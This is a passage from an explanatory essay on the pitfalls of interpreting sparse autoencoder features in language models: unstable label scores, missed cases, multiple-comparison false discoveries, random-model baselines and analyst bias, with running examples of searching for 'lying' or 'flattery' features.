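Suppose the actual activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the model predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 60/√(48 × 80), or 0.97, so the label scores almost as high as it could even though it misses the weaker activation entirely.

This scoring method is called simulation. Cheaper methods ask the scoring model easier questions:

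| Method | What the scoring model does with the label |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token |
| Detection | Picks out the snippets that activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether marked tokens in a snippet fit the label |
| Purity | Rates whether each snippet contains the concept, so that a program can check whether the strongest activations are all on snippets that do |

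*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the saving from detection and open-weight models at about 150-fold, which is what makes scoring practical for large dictionaries.

OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, which AI Singapore reposted in 2024, that the vast majority of the original explanations scored poorly and that people wrote better ones. Even the high-scoring labels were less accurate than they looked. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) took 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 and measured how well each label predicted when its neuron was active. The measure was F1, which combines the share of matching texts that activate the neuron with the share of activations that the label covers:

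F1 = 2 × (share that activate × share covered) / (share that activate + share covered)

A perfect label scores 1, and the labels averaged 0.56. The invented sailing label, with shares of 30% and 40%, would get 0.34.

Part of the problem is the choice of text for scoring. Bills and colleagues scored each label on top-activating and random excerpts, which leaves out most mid-range activations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 17 scoring measures by how well they identified the right explanation in cases where it was already known. On GPT-2 Small, ordinary correlation ranked first, scoring 0.99 out of 1, while correlation computed on top-activating and random samples ranked 15th, scoring 0.67.

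Simulation scores can also hide what kind of error a label contains, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) measures several properties separately. In one example, a feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". A language model that writes new sentences from this label will mostly write about clothing, and these sentences won't activate the feature. *FADE* calls this low clarity. Another feature responds strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers its purity.

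In one set of labels for features of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 10% by simulation score were only marginally better than average on clarity, and worse on purity. Puri and colleagues suspect this is because the labelling model's training had rewarded high simulation scores. A user who filtered this set by score would have kept more polysemantic features.

The scores are also unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features per experiment while varying one part of the procedure at a time. To measure reliability, they used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

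reliability = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within a feature)

Simulation and detection scores remained reliable when the labels were reworded, with reliabilities of at least 0.82. But when a different random set of activating examples was drawn from the same texts, reliability was about zero for simulation and purity, and no higher than 0.18 for detection. For all three methods, the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another at about the chance rate or below. Average scores hardly changed, so checking only the average would not have revealed this instability.

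Changing the text corpus had a similar effect. Selecting features by simulation score gave different features even on the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. A difference between computer code and Wikipedia would be less surprising, since a feature might really be about code. This is worryingly similar to the BERT result, except that here the sample of examples changes a label's score instead of its meaning.

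A separate problem is that programs can build scoring questions that are answerable without the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. The snippets were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the activating ones the strongest activation was on the middle token. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating snippets, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

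Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. A rule that only counts the marks depends less on this reconstruction, and it still scored 0.969. There was little sign that the language models had used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. When Chen removed the position cue in a simulation test, one scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the labels do contain information. A browser that shows a score should also show what a rule could score without the label, because 0.84 is much less impressive when such a rule scores 0.98.

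On present evidence, a high score is a reason to read a feature's page, but not to skip the examples. Ranking features by score would be close to ranking them at random.

### Features that miss cases

A label can score low because the label is bad or because the feature is bad, and most scoring methods can't distinguish these causes. They also tend to focus on what a feature does when it is active. Measuring the cases a feature misses requires text that contains the concept, whether or not the feature is active on it.

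Anthropic tried searching for such text by having a version of Claude rate 160,000 snippets for their relevance to each of four concepts, then checking whether the matching features were active. One concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to study this way. For the other three, the features did not match the concepts perfectly, and there was some evidence that several features together covered a broad topic. Anthropic asked readers to treat these results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

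Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to do without both the search and the label:

1. They collected 15 snippets that activated a feature. Ten were top examples, and five came from a sample of the other activations that favoured stronger ones. Each snippet ran from ten tokens before the activating token to ten after it.
2. They gave these to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it for ten new snippets with the same shared traits and about the same variety.
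3. They ran the new snippets through the model. The share that activated the feature was its sensitivity.

Of 10,000 features sampled from a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, 2,061 passed two filters. A feature had to activate often enough to supply 15 snippets, and at least 90% of its snippets had to activate it again after being removed from their documents.

Most of the 2,061 had high sensitivity. But sensitivity had only a weak correlation (0.24) with a standard automatic interpretability score. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on interpretability, some were clearly missing cases:

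| Sensitivity | Features | Share of the 1,347 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 82 | 6.1% |
| 0.2 or less | 23 | 1.7% |
| 0 | 8 | 0.6% |

Tian and colleagues note that for three of the eight features in the last row, the fault may lie with the new snippets, which began with the words meant to activate the feature and so gave the model no context. More generally, snippets with less text before those words failed more often. Also, with only ten snippets per feature, a feature that responds to 20% of similar texts would score zero about 11% of the time. "Zero" is therefore best read as "low", and five features is a safer count than eight.

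The general finding of low sensitivity is better supported, because human annotators checked it. They compared new snippets with a feature's real examples without knowing where each snippet came from. They rated 79% of the 62 snippets that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of real activating snippets. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. Some annotators had co-written the paper, but the blinding and the control snippets make this less of a worry.

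Some of these features may depend on a property that neither GPT-4.1 mini nor the annotators noticed. Such a feature would be consistent, but its examples would not make the property clear. Someone using a feature browser still couldn't predict from the page when the feature will be active.

Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. The training objective rewards an SAE for using few features, so a "maths" feature may stay inactive on text about algebra because a separate "algebra" feature already covers it. Larger dictionaries have more of these narrow features, and they also had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000. The trend was the same across seven types of SAE.

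These averages leave out many features. The filter for snippets that no longer worked out of context removed 51% of the features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest. Tian and colleagues point out that the filter may favour simple features.

The automatic interpretability score also underrated some features. Tian and colleagues looked at features with high sensitivity and low interpretability scores, and most of them seemed easy to interpret. Hiding low-scoring features therefore removes some good ones, and the high-scoring features that remain will still include a few that fail to activate in most of the cases they should. If one of those is supposed to detect harmful requests, its failure to activate on a particular request is only weak evidence that the request is harmless.

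### What a feature page could show

The evidence supports several changes to the standard page, but most of it comes from image experiments or language models rather than from people using feature browsers.

The change with the most support is to show examples from the whole activation range. The experiment with less extreme photographs supports it, as does *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which found that labels scored significantly better when the labelling model saw examples from across the range instead of only the top ones. On the sailing page, four random snippets from each of the five bands would include about eight on sailing, rather than 20 out of 20. It would be best to keep the bands separate and show the share of activations in each, because weak activations can be noisy and a mixed list might make a good feature look meaningless.

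Researchers still differ on which examples to use when judging a feature. *ScopeSAE* (2026) has GPT-4o judge features from their top examples alone. *DLM-Scope* (2026) adds lower-ranked snippets and random ones, on which the feature is usually inactive.

Random inactive snippets are of little use, though. A typical feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a snippet about tax law doesn't help anyone decide between "sailing" and "sailing races". Near-misses, which resemble the examples but don't activate the feature, would help more. Borowski and colleagues found that people tended to predict better when they saw weakly activating images along with strong ones, although the weak images were the opposite extreme rather than near-misses. Three participants said the weak images were important to their decisions. OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanations scored higher after it generated possible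 counterexamples, was given the neuron's activations on them and revised its explanation. Tian and colleagues' method produces near-misses as a by-product, so a browser could show the new snippets that failed to activate the feature.

Whole documents should be one click away from each snippet, as SAEfarer's users requested. The filter in the sensitivity study tested whether snippets still activated a feature without the rest of the document. For 79% of the features it checked in the largest dictionaries, more than a tenth of the snippets did not. Some of these failures may come from the snippet's abrupt start rather than the loss of meaningful text, but either way the snippet alone isn't enough to explain the activation.

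Finally, the page could hide the label until the user has typed a guess. Otherwise the label may act as an anchor, a first impression that affects how the user reads everything after it. Tian and colleagues saw something similar in early trials with a language model. Its new snippets activated the feature less often when it was given the automatic label along with the examples than when it was given the examples alone. They attributed this to labels that were too general. This doesn't show that people would make the same mistake, but typing a guess first takes only a few seconds. The stored guesses would also be useful, because a feature that people describe in very different ways probably needs a closer look, whatever its label's score.

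## False discoveries when many features are inspected

A better feature page helps a researcher judge one feature at a time. But a researcher looking for the features behind a behaviour may screen thousands, and with that many, some will look relevant by chance.

### What chance produces in a large dictionary

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, and 60 of them respond differently when the model lies. A researcher collects honest answers and lies, and tests every feature for a difference between the two. Each test gives a p-value, the probability that a feature with no real difference would by chance show one at least as large as the one observed. The researcher keeps every feature with a p-value below 5%. The test has 80% power, so it detects a real difference 80% of the time.

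true hits = 60 × 0.80 = 48

false hits = 16,324 × 0.05 = 816

share of hits that are false = 816/864 = 94%

Each test worked as intended. The 5% level limits how many of the irrelevant features pass, but the researcher needs to know what share of the passing features are irrelevant, and that depends on how rare the relevant ones are. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) gives a milder example, in which 10 of 100 possible correlations are real. Testing at the same level and power produces about 13 discoveries, of which 5 are false.

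The false hits are hard to recognise because each one differs between the honest answers and the lies in this sample, and each has a page with a label and top examples. If one of them is a feature for insurance contracts, a researcher can easily think of a reason why lying would involve insurance.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the level by the number of tests. Here a p-value would have to be below 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003, which keeps the chance of even one false hit to 5% at most. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. For *m* tests and a target rate *q*, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one for which

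*p*ₖ ≤ (*k*/*m*) × *q*

and keeps it along with all the smaller ones. Take five p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.6, and a target of 5%. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure keeps the first three. Bonferroni would keep only the first, and a researcher who made no correction would keep four.

For the 16,384 features, the average results would be roughly as follows, if all 60 real differences are equally large:

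| Rule | True hits | False hits | True hits with four times the text | False hits with four times the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48 | 816 | 60 | 816 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% | 3 | Under 1 | 58 | 3 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 2 | Under 1 | 50 | Under 1 |

On the original sample, the corrections remove nearly all the true hits along with the false ones. Using four times as much text brings the true hits back. Without a correction, all 816 false hits would remain even with the extra text, because 5% of irrelevant features pass regardless of sample size. Running a model on more text is usually cheap, whereas a medical researcher would need four times as many patients. The text must be varied, because a thousand tokens from ten documents provide much less evidence than a thousand tokens from a thousand documents.

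### Forking paths

Both corrections require knowing how many tests were run, and researchers who choose their analyses as they go can't easily count them. In the lying example, the researcher could average a feature's activation over the whole answer or take its maximum, include the question or leave it out, use a middle layer or a late one, and keep or drop features that are active on nearly everything. With only two options each, these four choices give 16 possible analyses. Each may be sensible, and if the researcher finds nothing memorable with the first, trying the second will seem like the natural next step.

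The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. Pu and Kay, in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, define the problem for visual analytics as "unaddressed flexibility in data analysis that leads to unreliable conclusions". This includes multiple comparisons, but a researcher who runs only one of the 16 analyses also has the problem if different data would have led them to choose another. Dividing the significance level by 16 doesn't fix this, because the analyses overlap and the researcher may not know which others were possible.

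Pu and Kay also point out that corrections for multiple tests are of little use to someone who wants an estimate rather than a yes or no. They suggest regularisation, which pulls estimates from small samples towards the average, though they knew of no visual analytics tool that used it. It would be easy to apply to SAEfarer's error rates. If the model gets 10% of all articles wrong, the browser could add 20 imaginary articles, 2 of them errors, to each feature's count. A feature with 4 errors on 5 articles would then drop from 80% to 24% (6/25), while one with 300 errors on 500 articles would only drop from 60% to 58%.

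### How often people report noise

*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people mistake noise for a finding. The researchers gave 28 participants an interactive charting tool and asked them to report any reliable observations about data on shopping and sleep. The data were synthetic, so the researchers could score each observation as true or false.

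Garg and Wang (2022) describe the study's design in *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*, a set of university lecture slides. The sleep data had 10 attributes, such as stress level and hours of sleep, and the shopping data had 12. Each dataset contained half as many real relationships as attributes, and the program generated the other attributes independently of one another. Participants reported an average of 5.5 insights each. The researchers worked out from video, eye tracking and interviews that each participant had also made about 22 comparisons without reporting anything.

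Over 60% of the reported insights were wrong. Pu and Kay quote an accuracy of 37.5% and a false discovery rate of 73.8%. The false discovery rate covers only claims that a relationship existed, while accuracy also counts claims that there was none, which people apparently got right more often. A background in statistics did not significantly affect accuracy.

The result is partly due to how rare the real relationships were. Ten attributes make 45 pairs, of which only 5 were really related, so someone who named pairs at random would be wrong 89% of the time. Participants did somewhat better than that, although they also made other kinds of claim, such as which age group shopped most. In the SAE example, fewer than one feature in 250 is relevant, so a person equally good at spotting patterns would be wrong much more often.

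Leilani Battle and Jeffrey Heer (2019) found far fewer errors in a study where people used Tableau, a commercial charting program, to answer specific questions, such as which of four parts of an aircraft seemed to suffer the most damage. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 20% of the answers were wrong and that Battle and Heer concluded their participants were cautious. They thought their participants' greater experience and the more focused tasks might explain the difference.

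A focused question leaves less room for forking paths. But the aircraft question is also about the records in the dataset, so a careful reader can answer it without inference, while Zgraggen and colleagues scored claims about the process that generated the data. People use feature browsers to answer both kinds of question. They will probably answer "Which feature is most active on this sentence?" correctly, because it is about data they already have, like the aircraft question. Answering "Is this the model's lying feature?" requires an inference about text nobody has looked at yet.

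Sarma and colleagues then ran an experiment that penalized mistakes. Each of 180 participants played a business analyst looking at 12, 16 or 20 charts at once, one for each sales region. Each region had 200 stores, but its chart was based on only 20 of them. Participants had to select the regions where the average profit across all 200 stores was positive. About 70% of the regions were unprofitable. Participants gained 50 points for selecting a profitable region and lost 150 for selecting an unprofitable one. They lost 40 for leaving out a profitable region and gained 10 for leaving out an unprofitable one. Good scores earned a cash bonus.

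A third of the participants saw a dot for each store. Another third saw the mean with a 50% confidence interval, and the rest saw a curve of how likely each value of the mean was. Sarma and colleagues compared them with two statistical rules applied to the same data:

| | False discovery rate | Participants who scored worse than uncorrected testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | Higher than uncorrected testing | 80% |
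| Interval | 39% | 48% |
| Curve | 34% | 35% |
| Uncorrected testing | 43% to 46% | |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 5% to 17% | |

The displays that showed uncertainty helped people beat uncorrected testing, but not the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The researchers had set the points to encourage a false discovery rate of 25%, which no group achieved. That target is a little strict, because someone trying only to maximize points should select any region that is at least 64% likely to be profitable. But even someone who followed that rule perfectly would be wrong on fewer than 36% of selections, and the average person shown intervals was wrong on at least 36%.

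People also did not become more cautious as the number of charts grew. When the charts showed intervals, they wrongly selected 14% or 15% of the regions whether there were 12 or 20. Only two of the 180 participants described taking the whole set of charts into account or applying a stricter standard from the start. One of them had "[a]dded 50% to length of bars", which is a crude but reasonable correction. Many more became cautious only after losing points. Feature browsers don't deduct points, so their users would not have that prompt.

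The experiment can't separate the effect of the displays from the effect of the points, because every group had the same points. People who made fewer false discoveries also missed more of the profitable regions. Still, the comparison between displays is fair, and it suggests an easy change to ranked lists of features. The browser could draw an interval around each score instead of showing only the score.

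### Exploration as model checking

Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, object to treating exploration and confirmation as separate stages. They describe looking at a chart as a model check, in which people compare the chart with what they expected to see. Someone looking at house prices by neighbourhood might expect a bell curve, notice that a few neighbourhoods don't fit, and revise that expectation. On this view, an analyst who opens 30 charts is often improving one model of the data, and many of the charts lead to no claim at all, so the charts do not amount to 30 separate tests of "no relationship".

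The 60% figure is not an estimate of how often working analysts reach false conclusions. Zgraggen and colleagues' program had assigned the relationships at random, so anything the participants knew about sleep or shopping was useless and could even mislead them. Sarma and colleagues add that participants lost nothing by being wrong. They may have reported every pattern that might be worth following up, and a list of leads could be quite acceptable even if 60% of them were false.

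It does show that people asked for reliable observations will report mostly noise when real relationships are rare and reporting carries no penalty. Hullman and Gelman don't dispute this, and they cite the experiment as evidence that charting tools encourage people to make inferences without testing them. They also criticise tools that hide how much the data vary by showing averages by default. They propose that software let people state the model they have in mind and compare the data with it.

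Feature browsing may resemble analysis of the synthetic datasets more than ordinary business analysis does. Nobody knows which features an SAE dictionary should contain, and researchers' expectations about them have been tested and corrected much less than what a shop manager knows about customers before opening a chart.

### Counting every comparison

Zgraggen and colleagues turned each participant's insights into hypotheses and tested them in three ways, all at the 5% level:

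| Test | False discovery rate |
|---|---|
| On the data the participant had explored | 11% |
| On the same data, correcting for every comparison the participant made | 6% |
| On new data | 4.6% |

Testing the insights on the same data that participants had explored removed most of the false ones, but still left twice as many as the significance level should allow. Accounting for all the comparisons, including the roughly 22 that each participant made but never mentioned, worked nearly as well as collecting new data. However, the researchers had to go through the recordings by hand to count them.

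Zhao and colleagues' program, AWARE, counts the statistical tests a user makes while exploring data. It treats a chart of the whole dataset as description, but counts a chart as a test once the user filters it. If someone filters to people earning over $50,000 and looks at the split between men and women, the program tests whether that split differs from the split in the full dataset. The user can change or delete the test. AWARE uses alpha-investing, in which the user starts with a set amount of allowed error, uses some on each test, and regains some with each discovery. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure doesn't suit this kind of work because it requires all the p-values before it can accept any of them, and an analyst exploring data wants an answer at each step.

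A correction for multiple comparisons has to count every feature the user ranked. A feature browser could easily log the pages a user opens, but that count would be too low. A user who sorts 16,384 features by how much they differ between honest answers and lies, and then opens the top 20, has compared all 16,384. SAEfarer's users did something similar each time they ranked the features by error rate.

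*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) searched an SAE with about 131,000 features for the one that best predicted the answer in each of its datasets. Some of the selected features made sense. For example, the best feature for telling whether a historical figure was male responds to references to women. But some had incorrect automatic labels, and others appeared unrelated to the meaning of the task.

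### Testing again on fresh text

The most straightforward remedy is to test findings on new data. An analyst with only one dataset has to set part of it aside, which leaves less to explore and makes every test weaker, but a researcher testing features can avoid this by running more text through the model.

One repetition may not be enough, though. Suppose the researcher takes the 864 hits from the lying example and tests them again at the 5% level on a fresh sample of the same size. About 38 of the 48 true hits will pass again, along with 41 of the 816 false ones, so more than half of the remaining hits are still false. A third sample leaves about 31 true hits and 2 false ones. Each round removes about 95% of the remaining false hits and 20% of the remaining true ones.

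This works only if the researcher fixes the analysis before seeing the fresh text. If the first attempt fails and the researcher switches from average activation to maximum, the fresh text has become part of the exploration. Taking at least one sample from a different source also helps, because the BERT neurons' apparent meanings changed from one collection to another. If the lies in the first two samples all came from the same set of role-playing prompts, a feature for role-play would pass both times.

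### Hiding the real plot, and guessing first

Two other remedies work on the person instead of the data. One is the lineup, in which the analyst tries to pick the real plot out of a set of decoys generated without any real pattern. With 19 decoys, a person who sees no difference has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice counts as evidence at the 5% level. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study which found that people using lineups sometimes outperformed statistical tests.

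Good decoys are hard to make. Koonchanok and colleagues warn that real data usually have more structure than a simple random model, so the real plot can stand out for reasons unrelated to the analyst's hypothesis. Features would have the same problem. Twenty snippets that strongly activate a feature will stand out from sets of random snippets, as they did for most of the BERT neurons, but this shows only that the snippets have something in common.

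A more useful lineup would test the label. The browser could show the label "lying" and ask the user to pick out the matching feature from among 19 others that are active on the same kind of text, such as features for apologies, denials and courtroom testimony. The browser would have to show examples that weren't used to write the label. If people couldn't pick the right feature, the label would be too vague or wrong.

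Koonchanok and colleagues tested the other remedy, having people state what they expect before they see the data. Participants got a question, such as how programmers' incomes relate to their free time. They tilted a line on an empty chart to show the relationship they expected and used a slider to show how sure they were. They then saw a sample of data, which might be misleading, and described what they thought the true relationship was. Participants who stated their expectations first made 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries than those who gave their beliefs only after seeing the data.

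In a second experiment, the researchers added displays that highlighted either evidence against the participant's belief or the uncertainty of the sample. Neither helped significantly. This does not necessarily conflict with Sarma and colleagues, because participants here also stated their beliefs, which left less room for the displays to improve results.

The benefit may not carry over fully to features. Koonchanok and colleagues chose questions about common knowledge, and surveyed 40 crowd workers so that the true relationships would reflect common beliefs. People's expectations were therefore a good guide to the truth, and reminding people of them was likely to help. A researcher's expectation about feature 26625 isn't backed by common knowledge. Writing down a prediction is still worthwhile because it separates what the researcher predicted from what the researcher made up afterwards.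 The researcher can check a prediction such as "This feature will be active on at least half of these 40 lies" against fresh text and may find that it was wrong.

### Training a second dictionary

Testing on new text can show that a feature responds to lies, but the feature may still be an artifact of the particular SAE. To check this, researchers train a second SAE on the same activations with a different random seed, which sets the SAE's starting values, and look for the same features in it.

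Comparing two SAEs requires a rule for when two features count as the same. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a strict one. Each feature has a decoder direction, which is its dictionary direction, and an encoder direction, which determines when it is active. A program pairs the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature is shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosines are above 0.7. Random directions would almost never reach 0.7, but the threshold is still fairly loose, since it allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees.

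Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. The overlap tended to be larger between SAEs for smaller models, and between smaller SAEs for the same model.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of the features had a strict match in the reference after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens was only modestly worse at reconstructing the model's activations, and more data did not consistently raise the automatic interpretability scores. A browser could therefore display good scores for a dictionary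 whose features would be quite different after training on more text.

One extra SAE gives only a yes or a no for each feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trains several and estimates how likely each feature is to come back:

reappearance probability = number of other SAEs with a match / number of other SAEs

A few runs give only a rough estimate of how likely a feature is to reappear. A feature that appears in none of five other SAEs could still have a chance of reappearing as high as 45%.

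Ghosh and colleagues summarise the research as showing that unstable features, those that don't reappear in another SAE, contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and fall within small groups of dimensions that do reappear. Two SAEs may therefore capture the same structure but divide it into different features, much as a circle can be cut into different arcs. If the lying feature has no match in the second SAE, the researcher should first check whether several of that SAE's features together cover the same region of activation space. If they do, the claim may still hold in a weaker form, about the region rather than a single feature. If nothing in the second SAE separates lies from honest answers, the original result was probably due to chance.

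### Dead salmon and random models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis identified parts of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with 300 sentences from film reviews and an untrained version of BERT with random weights. Several directions in the activations correlated with review sentiment at the uncorrected 5% level. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance, and no correction would remove that result. The random network still passes along information about which words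 are in the sentence, and a word like "terrible" may be enough to predict the sentiment.

The paper therefore recommends comparing a result with the same analysis on random models, and not only with guessing:

*p* = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random models)

The paper used 100 random models; with 20, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/21, or 4.8%. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random models. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers were distinguishable. The scores of the indistinguishable probes are no evidence that training put the information in those layers, though the layers may still contain it.

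Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the equivalent test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of about the same size. A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The trained and random models got similar scores in many settings, especially at the larger sizes. As a control, they also fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, with new noise each time a word appeared. Labels for those features scored close to chance.

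The features of random models show how this happens. One feature is active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label describes people or entities "possessing or having authority over something". Other features respond to "papers", "small" or "tasks". A random model turns a word into a similar vector each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. Such single-word features are easy to label and score.

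Heap and colleagues found that a simple measure did separate the two kinds of model. For each token, they took its share *s* of the feature's total activation over the top examples, and calculated the entropy:

entropy = −(sum of *s* × log *s* over all tokens)

With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in the trained models but stayed low in the random models. Some features of the trained models had both high entropy and well-scoring labels, so they responded to many different words with a common meaning. Heap and colleagues take these features as the sign of learned concepts. They argue that a high average score is not evidence that SAEs find something in trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing. Feature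 pages could show the entropy next to the label's score, which would at least warn readers about single-word features.

A researcher can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. These SAEs were only 3% to 8% behind fully trained ones when five features at a time were used to predict a concept. So if a set of features predicts lying well, that is weak evidence that the SAE has learned the right directions.

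Researchers can still write down ideas before testing them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that its framework isn't meant for exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. Running the formal test on every feature would also be impractical. With 16,384 features, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of about 0.000003, and the formula needs at least about 330,000 random models to produce one that small.

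A method that needs less computation is to use the features of one random model as decoys. The researcher trains an SAE of the same size on the random model and gives it the same honest answers and lies. If 864 features pass in the trained model and 820 in the random one, nearly all the hits are what chance and word choice would produce. If only 100 pass in the random one, most of the 864 probably depend on something the model learned. The researcher can raise the threshold until hardly any decoys pass, though the decoys don't identify which individual hits depend on learning. The site that hosts a dictionary could train the random version once, and every user could then run the comparison.

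## How expectations steer what analysts look at

Fresh text, random models and corrections for multiple comparisons guard against chance patterns in the data. Researchers also make errors because of what they expect to find. Their expectations affect which features they open, in what order, and when they stop searching.

### Anchoring and confirmation bias at the screen

A cognitive bias is an error of judgement that is systematic, involuntary and hard to avoid. *A Task-based Taxonomy of Cognitive Biases for Information Visualization* (Dimara, Franconeri and colleagues, 2018) lists 154 of them. The two that matter most for browsing are anchoring, which is relying too heavily on the first information one gets, and confirmation bias, which affects both what people look for and how they weigh what they find.

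Suppose a researcher wants to know which features are behind a model's habit of flattering its users. The first feature found is labeled "compliments", so the researcher then searches for "praise" and "admiration". Because of this anchoring, the researcher doesn't think to try "agreement", although the model may flatter people mainly by agreeing with their mistakes. The researcher would also show confirmation bias by opening only the features whose labels look promising, skimming past the snippets that don't fit, and stopping after finding three that do. The data/frame model predicts much of this, since in that model the first explanation determines what seems relevant.

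It is harder to show that a real researcher has done this. Dimara and colleagues point out that a visual illusion can be checked against something we can measure, whereas a judgement is biased only relative to a standard of rationality that scholars still dispute. They also found that most experiments on cognitive bias used short texts with little or no data, and that few had tested whether a particular bias affects people using visualisations.

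### Scoring bias from clicks

Software can record what people open. In *Warning, Bias May Occur*, Wall, Blaha and colleagues proposed using these records to detect signs of bias during an analysis. They compare the user with an imaginary one who picks items at random, with every item equally likely each time.

With *N* items and *k* clicks, the random user would reach this many different items on average:

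expected = (*N*ᵏ − (*N* − 1)ᵏ) / *N*ᵏ⁻¹ = *N* × (1 − (1 − 1/*N*)ᵏ)

The second form is easier to follow, because (1 − 1/*N*)ᵏ is the chance that *k* random clicks all miss a given item. The coverage score is then:

*b* = 1 − (different items opened / expected), or 0 if the user opened more than expected

In a dictionary of 1,000 features, 100 random clicks would reach about 95 different features. An analyst who clicked 100 times on only 40 features would score 1 − 40/95, or 0.58. A score of 0 means no sign of bias, and 1 is the maximum.

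The score works less well for larger dictionaries. With a million features, 100 random clicks would almost never land on the same feature twice, so the score is practically the share of clicks that were return visits. Someone who opened 100 different features would score 0, even if all of them came from one search for "praise".

Wall and colleagues have other metrics that could detect this. One divides the range of an attribute into equal groups and counts how many the user has visited. If a researcher opened only the quarter of features that activate most often, this score would approach 0.75. Another tests whether the user's clicks are distributed like the data. In their example, an analyst makes 75% of their clicks on black cars when only 15% of the suspect vehicles are black.

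The second of these scores is hard to interpret because it is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the test's p-value. A user who clicked at random would score about 0.5 on average, because random clicking spreads p-values evenly between 0 and 1. With enough clicks, even a slightly uneven pattern would score close to 1.

### Focus and bias look alike

The analyst who scored 0.58 may be an expert who knew from earlier work that one family of features mattered and went back and forth between its members to compare them. Wall and colleagues acknowledge that experts and biased analysts can leave very similar records. In their example, a supervisor has assigned an analyst only the female suspects, and the metrics would indicate a gender bias.

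A better baseline would help, but someone would have to define sensible clicking for each task in advance. Wall and colleagues leave this to future work and suggest that users could mark their own focus as deliberate.

The scores also don't measure how people interpret what they open. A researcher could click on 95 features at random, score 0, and still see flattery in every one. And because the metrics cover only the items in the dataset, they can't show that the dictionary lacks the feature the researcher needs. A high score means the clicks were concentrated, which is a reason to ask the user a question but not to conclude that the user is biased.

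### A test with basketball players

In 2019, the same group tried the metrics on real users in *A Formative Study of Interactive Bias Metrics in Visual Analytics*. Ten people used an interactive scatterplot of 18 statistics to sort 100 professional basketball players, whose names were hidden, into five positions. Some participants read descriptions of the positions based on size (for example, centres are usually the largest players), while others read descriptions based on role (for example, centres block a lot of shots). The researchers told everyone to use all the data.

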